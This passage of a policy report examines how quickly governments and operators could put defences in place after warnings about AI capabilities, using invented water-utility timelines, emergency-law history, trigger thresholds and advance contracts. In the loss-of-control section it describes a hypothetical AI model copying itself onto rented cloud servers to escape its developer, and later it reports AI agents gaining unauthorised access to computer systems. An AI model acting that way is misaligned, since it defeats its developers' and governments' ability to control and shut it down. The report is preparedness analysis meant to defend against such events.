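| List the exposed controllers | 2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Disconnect them from the internet | 3 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Obtain money | 20 | 6–25 | 3–22 |
| Write the specification and choose a supplier | 5 | 26–30 | 18–22 |
| Wait for delivery | 3 | 31–33 | 23–25 |
| Install and test, one site a week | 10 | 34–43 | 26–35 |
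| Train staff | 2 | 44–45 | 34–35 |

The utility finishes in week 45 if it does one step at a time. It finishes in week 35 if it overlaps some steps. Applying for money while disconnecting the controllers saves three weeks, choosing a supplier while waiting for the money saves five, and training staff during the last two installations saves two. Both plans take more than six months but less than twelve.

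In both plans, disconnection protects the pumps from attack over the internet by the end of week 5, but someone then has to visit every site daily. If each visit takes half an hour including the drive, ten sites need 35 hours a week, nearly all of one technician's working time. In the parallel plan, the visits go on for 20 weeks before the first gateway is installed. Installation then occupies the second technician, so for the first few weeks nobody is free to repair a burst pipe. The plan allows visits and installation to overlap, but if either technician falls ill, one of the two jobs has to stop.

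Real utilities face the same difficulty. Without remote and automated control, Concord, New Hampshire, would need more than twice as many staff to run its water treatment plant, its superintendent told New Hampshire Bulletin. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026) reports that cyberattacks have forced dozens of water utilities in recent years to take systems offline, work manually or suspend billing and customer services.

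The utility could speed up the parallel plan by getting money sooner or by borrowing installers.

| Change to the parallel plan | Finished by week |
|---|---|
| No change | 35 |
| A visiting crew equips two sites a week | 30 |
| Money arrives in 2 weeks | 20 |
| Both | 15 |

Getting the money quickly saves 15 weeks, and the crew saves 5. An emergency contract that cut supplier selection to a week would save nothing in the 35-week plan, because the utility chooses its supplier while waiting for money. It would save three weeks in the 20-week plan. Installation takes up half the total time only once the funding delay is removed.

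If the money took 56 weeks, about as long as the federal water grants may have taken, the parallel plan would take 71 weeks. The utility in the example is too small to apply for those grants.

### Operators or government procedure

Some security specialists think operators' staff shortages and old equipment delay defences more than government procedure does. The evidence on staffing is strong. Philip Stupak, a former assistant national cyber director, told a conference in October that small water utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors, MeriTalk reported. He now works for ISC2, an association of cybersecurity professionals, which has an interest in more security jobs. His account is still plausible because most utilities are small. More than 97% of the country's 156,000 public water systems serve fewer than 10,000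 customers, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute, a non-profit that trains small organisations.

The view is easiest to test where the government already had the power and the agencies had budgets. CISA's order on unsupported devices needed no public comments, but CISA allowed 12 to 18 months for replacement. It also gave agencies 180 days to prepare for the new patching deadlines. Both periods reflect CISA's judgement of what agencies could manage, and some agencies could perhaps have worked faster. CISA also told agencies to defer low-risk repairs while they dealt with urgent ones, which suggests that it saw technicians' time as a limit.

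Outside the federal government, many water utilities have not had the time or opportunity to use the free help available. EPA already offers free security assessments, and WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* describes a year's work that dealt with hundreds of flaws, which can be only a small fraction of the total across 156,000 systems. The Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot, which tested whether training works, sought up to 200 small and medium-sized utilities over two years, or about one for every 750 systems that serve fewer than 10,000 customers.

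For two other defences, most of the delay came from the government, and more technicians would not have shortened it. Hospitals could report a cyberattack within 72 hours using the staff they have, but CISA spent more than four years on the rule that will require them to. DNA suppliers had screening software for years before the government required anyone to buy from certified suppliers.

The staff shortage is also partly a result of limits on what federal money can pay for. *AWWA urges expanded U.S. cybersecurity support, measures* (2026) reports that the American Water Works Association, which represents water utilities, asked Congress to make cybersecurity training an eligible use of two federal water programmes. The association also wanted the Agriculture Department's Circuit Riders, travelling experts who help rural water systems, to cover cybersecurity. A change in the law could help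 utilities that cannot hire technicians because grants exclude training or small systems, although recruitment would still take months.

For most defences in the table that could be in place within twelve months, the slowest step is work by operators or their helpers. For those that would take longer, it is usually a rule, an award or a purchase. This is partly because a defence can be ready within twelve months when the government has already settled the law and the money, leaving only the technicians' work. Similarly, in the water example, installation becomes the main limit only when the money arrives quickly.

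So the view is right about patching and replacing equipment, but not about reporting, screening and grants. It also leaves out the time leaders take to decide. TSA had the power to issue security directives to pipeline operators for well over a decade before it first did so, and the Marine Corps took 21 months to award a first contract after its commanders requested armoured vehicles. Neither delay had much to do with technicians or formal rulemaking.

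### What governments could improvise

The August 2026 pilot by Mengesha and colleagues examines the government's own readiness for more kinds of threat than these cases cover. It defines a capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off access to a deployed AI model. The team assessed 13 of 65 such capabilities against imagined crises of four types: cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control of an AI system, and a dangerous concentration of power. It chose crises that differed as much as possible, for example by including both deliberate and accidental ones, and did not try to pick the most likely.

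For each pairing of a capability and a crisis, raters asked whether the government would need the capability, whether the government could field it in time without specific preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored how much the capability would help and how much harm it might do. Shutting down a cloud service in a crisis, for instance, might work well but also cut off hospitals that use the service.

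| Type of crisis | Gap between what the government would need and what it could improvise |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| Biological threat | 38% |
| Cyberattack | 36% |

The figures are roughly the share of pairings in which a government would need a capability but could not improvise it. They are lower for cyber and biological threats because existing institutions can do part of the work, as CISA, TSA and the health department did with powers they already had. Some loss-of-control crises required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so lacking one could make the others ineffective.

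The evidence is weak, mainly because the researchers did the rating themselves and rated each capability at most twice, which is too few to show how much raters disagree. They were limited by people's time, since a complete grid of 65 capabilities and 28 crises would need 1,820 judgements from each rater. They describe their results as "underpowered" and offer them as an illustration of the method.

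The method may also overstate the 26-percentage-point gap between cyber and loss of control, though it would be surprising if there were no gap at all. Raters assumed a generally competent government, so the cyber figure doesn't account for CISA losing about a third of its staff. Nobody has much experience of responding to a loss of control, and a rater who cannot picture an agency doing the job may mark it as impossible to improvise.

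The 64% cyber figure measures what the government can do during a crisis, such as coordinating a response, rather than the share of necessary defences that are ready. A government could score well on every cyber capability while most small water utilities had not protected their pumps.

For loss of control, the difficulty begins before any defence is installed. The researchers give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let them make the cloud company switch the machines off. An is-informed letter can stop a company offering a model to foreign users, but the company may no longer control a copy that has escaped. Faster patching would make other organisations' computers harder for the model to break into, but the model could still run on any rented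 server.

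## Preparing powers, money and contracts in advance

Officials can decide before any warning which agency would take charge if an AI model escaped its developer's control, and which law that agency would use. Some of the delay after the April 2026 warning came from questions that officials could have settled beforehand, such as how much to ask of AI developers and which models to cover.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, make an urgent case for early preparation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They consider what would happen if AI systems took over most AI research and compressed years of progress into months. Ordinary policymaking could not keep up, so governments would have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence arrived. Legal, institutional and physical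 safeguards "can take years to establish", they write, and would come too late if work began only once the dangerous systems existed. They accept that the evidence for such an acceleration is preliminary. But safeguards can be slow to establish with or without it, as CISA has spent more than four years on its reporting rule.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses three hypothetical emergencies to find gaps in the US government's preparation: an AI system escapes control, a foreign state steals a model, and an openly released model helps people make biological weapons. In two of the three, the developer's staff would notice the danger first, but the company had no duty to report a capability that it noticed outside a formal safety test. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why it mattered. The paper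 recommends an office to forecast capabilities and write response plans, with set triggers for starting each plan. It also recommends strengthening the reporting duty, but President Trump has since revoked the executive order that duty was based on.

A year later, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) similarly found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. A plan with a trigger would remove the days or weeks that officials spend working out who should act on a warning.

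### Drafts and laws that wait for a trigger

Britain prepared this way for the Second World War. Its War Book set out what each department would do when war came, and Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day, 24 August 1939. Officials had already drafted many of the regulations that followed. According to Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, the plan depended on existing emergency powers and on a series of War Books going back to 1911.

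A US agency could draft an interim final rule in advance, leaving blanks for the model's name and the test evidence. This would remove much of the drafting time but would not protect the rule from a lawsuit. The agency would do better to publish the draft in a quiet period, take comments and revise it, because it would then not have to claim an emergency to skip public comment. The draft would still need regular updating, because a court might not accept comments from years earlier as a response to a new threat.

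A legislature can also pass a power that officials may use only when stated conditions arise. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment to Britain's cyber bill proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or the AI systems running in it. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order. If officials closed a site to enforce the rules, its operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation.

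That would remove the time needed to pass an Act or make emergency regulations, though ministers would first have to write the regulations that created the power. But the minister could use it only with reasonable grounds to believe that a computer system had already been compromised, that AI had contributed, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. An evaluation showing that a model could cause such a compromise would not be enough.

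The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords, which suggests that the Commons had not adopted the amendment. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the idea but told ITPro that Britain relies too heavily on foreign technology companies (*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). A British minister could not use the power on a data centre in Virginia. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

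Legal powers to obtain information would help governments respond to warnings that come before any damage. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes that a government agency first coordinate containment of an AI incident and then investigate its cause, with legal authority to obtain access to the model. If that authority already existed, the agency would not have to negotiate for access while also trying to advise hospitals.

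### Money and contracts ready to use

In 2017 the World Bank set up an insurance scheme that would pay poor countries automatically once a disease outbreak met published criteria. An outside firm checked the figures, so payment did not require a minister's declaration. The scheme's insurance paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which killed more than 2,000 people, because too few people died in a second country. COVID-19 met the criteria only at the end of March 2020, three months after the first reports from China, and the scheme then paid about $196 million. Because the criteria included a minimum number of deaths, the scheme could not pay until people had died.

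A fund for AI warnings could use a test result as its trigger instead. Congress could widen the conditions of CISA's existing reserve, rather than create a new fund, so that a confirmed evaluation warning released a small first share without waiting for a vote in Congress.

Governments can also sign contracts before an emergency. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress told the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 2006 to set up contracts for supplies and services before disasters struck. FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers committed about $4.5 billion through such contracts for the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017, according to GAO. Officials can compare bids and settle terms in advance, so after a disaster they only have to place an order.

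The earlier example of a small water utility with ten pumping sites to protect shows how much these arrangements could save. The figures are again invented and assume that work on different steps overlaps.

| Arranged before the warning | Utility finishes by week |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 |
| A supply contract | 35 |
| A fund that pays within two weeks | 20 |
| The fund and the contract | 17 |
| The fund, the contract and a visiting crew | 12 |
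| All three, with the devices already in stock | 10 |

An advance contract, like an emergency one, saves time only if the money also arrives quickly. Only the last two rows fall within three months, and both rely on a crew that is already hired and trained.

Advance contracts can commit a government to the wrong purchase. Several European countries, including Britain, had flu vaccine contracts that came into force when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009. Britain began vaccinating 132 days later, because the manufacturers still had to make the vaccine. The outbreak proved fairly mild, and Britain had to negotiate its way out of part of one order because the contract had no break clause. A contract for network devices should therefore include a small guaranteed order, to keep the supplier interested, and an option to buy more.

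### Exercises

One weakness of the War Book was its assumption that officials who had never seen it could simply activate it, according to Mason's account of the memoirs of Ronald Wells, a civil servant who worked on it. Exercises are meant to prevent this problem. Wasil and colleagues wanted regular drills to check that a warning reaches the right people, and a short guide listing contacts at AI companies and cloud providers.

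*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a more senior-level RAND exercise, in which players, acting as a committee of the president's top security officials, had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Such a game can show where senior officials disagree, but not how long a supplier takes to deliver a gateway to a rural pumping station. A town could learn that by ordering one.

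An exercise is useful only if someone fixes the problems it reveals. Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016, but by June 2020 the government had completed fewer than half of the exercise's 22 recommendations. The exercise also covered a different disease from the one that arrived. Mengesha and colleagues point out that flu topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. They make a similar criticism of an older American set of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism and continued to shape federal planning long after the threat had changed.

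They recommend starting with preparations that help in most scenarios. In their small pilot, coordination ranked near the top under nearly every strategy they tried. They therefore suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis now, which costs little, and checking which officials already know the people they would need to call at AI companies, regulators and allied governments.

### Who declares that a threshold has been crossed

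Triggers do not settle who decides whether the condition has occurred. Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can break into hospital networks. The developer learns this first, but any restriction would hurt its business, so it has a reason to play down an ambiguous result. It might also overstate a result to make its product look powerful.

Developers disagree on where to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of three companies. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would add severe expected harm. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, and outsiders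 often cannot check because the tests are internal. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can prevent any action, as they have in climate negotiations.

Lawmakers have sometimes avoided the argument by setting thresholds for computing power. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A company can calculate the number of operations before anyone tests the model. But that number is a poor guide to any particular danger, and a smaller model may later match a larger one's abilities through better training.

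A description of the danger is closer to what officials care about but harder to apply. The *UK ASI Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, includes the ability to "independently gain unauthorised access" to computer systems in its list of capabilities. AI agents from several companies did that in the summer of 2026, so a court might find that existing models already qualify. Sobel introduced the bill in September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), as a private member's bill, a type that seldom becomes law without government support.

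Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, based on expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Only harm beyond what would happen without the model counts towards the threshold. In this invented example, the threshold is an extra $100 million a year in harm from attacks on hospitals, and two testers disagree about how often the model helps attackers succeed.

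| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $50 million | – |
| With the model, first tester | 20,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $200 million | $150 million |
| With the model, second tester | 20,000 | 1.4% | $500,000 | $140 million | $90 million |

The testers' results differ by 0.6 percentage points, enough for them to disagree about whether a public release crosses the threshold. The method multiplies the increase by a score for how widely the developer releases the model. If access for a few trusted partners scores 0.1, the increase falls to $15 million or $9 million, and both testers place it below the threshold. If open weights score 3, it rises to $450 million or $270 million, and both place it above. In those two cases, officials may be able to act without settling the dispute.

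The inputs are the weak point. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. Even a simple success rate can be uncertain. Mythos Preview completed the British simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the legal threshold were one success in five, this result would not show that the model had crossed it, because its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range would narrow to between 21% and 40%, which is entirely above the threshold.

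Requiring a second tester to confirm the first reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. In a hypothetical year with 20 new models, one has the dangerous capability. Each test wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, perhaps because the test answers leaked into its training data, and catches the dangerous one 80% of the time. Acting on one test would produce about two false alarms a year. Requiring two positive tests would cut that to about one every five years, but the chance of missing the dangerous model would rise from 20% to 36%. These figures assume that the tests fail independently, which they wouldn't if both testers used the same questions.

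It is probably best to use both standards. One credible result would be enough to start cheap and reversible steps, such as warning operators, updating the draft rule and asking suppliers for stock. Confirmation by a second tester would release most of the money and allow restrictions on companies. That tester should try to reproduce the first result, since a failure on a different test would prove little. A named official, accountable for the consequences, would then have to decide within, say, ten working days and publish the reasons.

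For this to work, the testers need independence and access to models. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the cyber bill concerning statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Without such powers, a developer that expects bad results can refuse to provide its model.

The choice of trigger event matters too. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied its own criteria for international escalation to ten incidents, some of them partly altered. Five met the criteria for escalation, two led only to a lower-level alert and three were discarded. One of the three was an alleged ricin plot, so the criteria may overlook some near misses. More usefully, the paper found that most existing laws require harm before a company must report. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical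 incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The paper favours a short list of events that always trigger escalation, as a single case of smallpox does under WHO rules.

They also warn against triggers that never switch off. Once every leading model can break into a hospital network, officials would learn to ignore a trigger based on that ability. For continuing harms, they suggest basing the trigger on an unusual change in the rate or severity. For an evaluation warning, the equivalent would be a jump beyond what freely available models can already do.

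### What speed can cost

Prepared powers are also easier to misuse. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows AI research at every company except a favoured one. Secrecy adds to the danger. American presidents have kept draft emergency orders ready since the Cold War, and the public has never seen the full set. Commerce gave no detailed reasons when it stopped Anthropic's models in June, so outsiders could not tell whether it had treated the company fairly. A law requiring officials to publish their reasons within days would give courts and rival companies a stated justification to challenge, though it would not prevent every abuse.

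Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in September 1939 and kept them until February 1952, by which time police were asking drivers for them at ordinary traffic stops. In the United States, the national emergency President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force because each president has renewed it. Expiry dates are the usual answer, but TSA's pipeline directives also expire every year, and the agency keeps renewing them. An expiry date limits a power much more reliably when the legislature must vote to extend the power. In Britain, the seven-day report to Parliament in Sobel's amendment would be a weaker check than the approval that emergency regulations need.

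Hurried buying wastes money. The British health department spent about £12.1 billion on masks, gowns and other protective equipment in the 2020–21 financial year, and wrote off £8.7 billion of that in its audited accounts.

| Reason for the write-off | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market prices fell after the purchase | £4.7 billion |
| Unsuitable for health and social care | £2.6 billion |
| Surplus likely to expire before use | £0.75 billion |
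| Defective | £0.67 billion |

The losses are a serious argument against buying in a panic, but they also partly support buying earlier, because more than half came from paying peak prices. The National Audit Office estimated that equipment bought for £12.5 billion between February and July 2020 would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. Contracts with agreed prices could have avoided some of the extra cost, if suppliers had honoured them while other governments were restricting exports. Planners would also have needed to choose the right items, since the national stockpile contained no gowns.

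False alarms can damage trust in later warnings. After the 2009 flu, critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and pointed to advisers with links to vaccine makers. An independent review later found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced its decisions, but the suspicion had already spread. Hospitals that disconnect equipment after two AI warnings and see no attacks may ignore the third, even if their precautions prevented the attacks. Having a second tester confirm each warning would help, as would keeping the first response small.

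Public comment catches mistakes that officials miss. In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed export controls on "intrusion software", the tools that hackers use to break into computers. Security researchers replied that the wording would also cover the tools they used to test networks, and could force them to seek a licence before reporting a flaw to a foreign company. The department received more than 250 comments, dropped the proposal and helped renegotiate the international agreement behind it. If it had issued the text as an emergency rule, without taking comments first, defenders would have been among the first to need licences. Officials would be tempted to write similar rules after an AI warning, and they could publish drafts for comment now.
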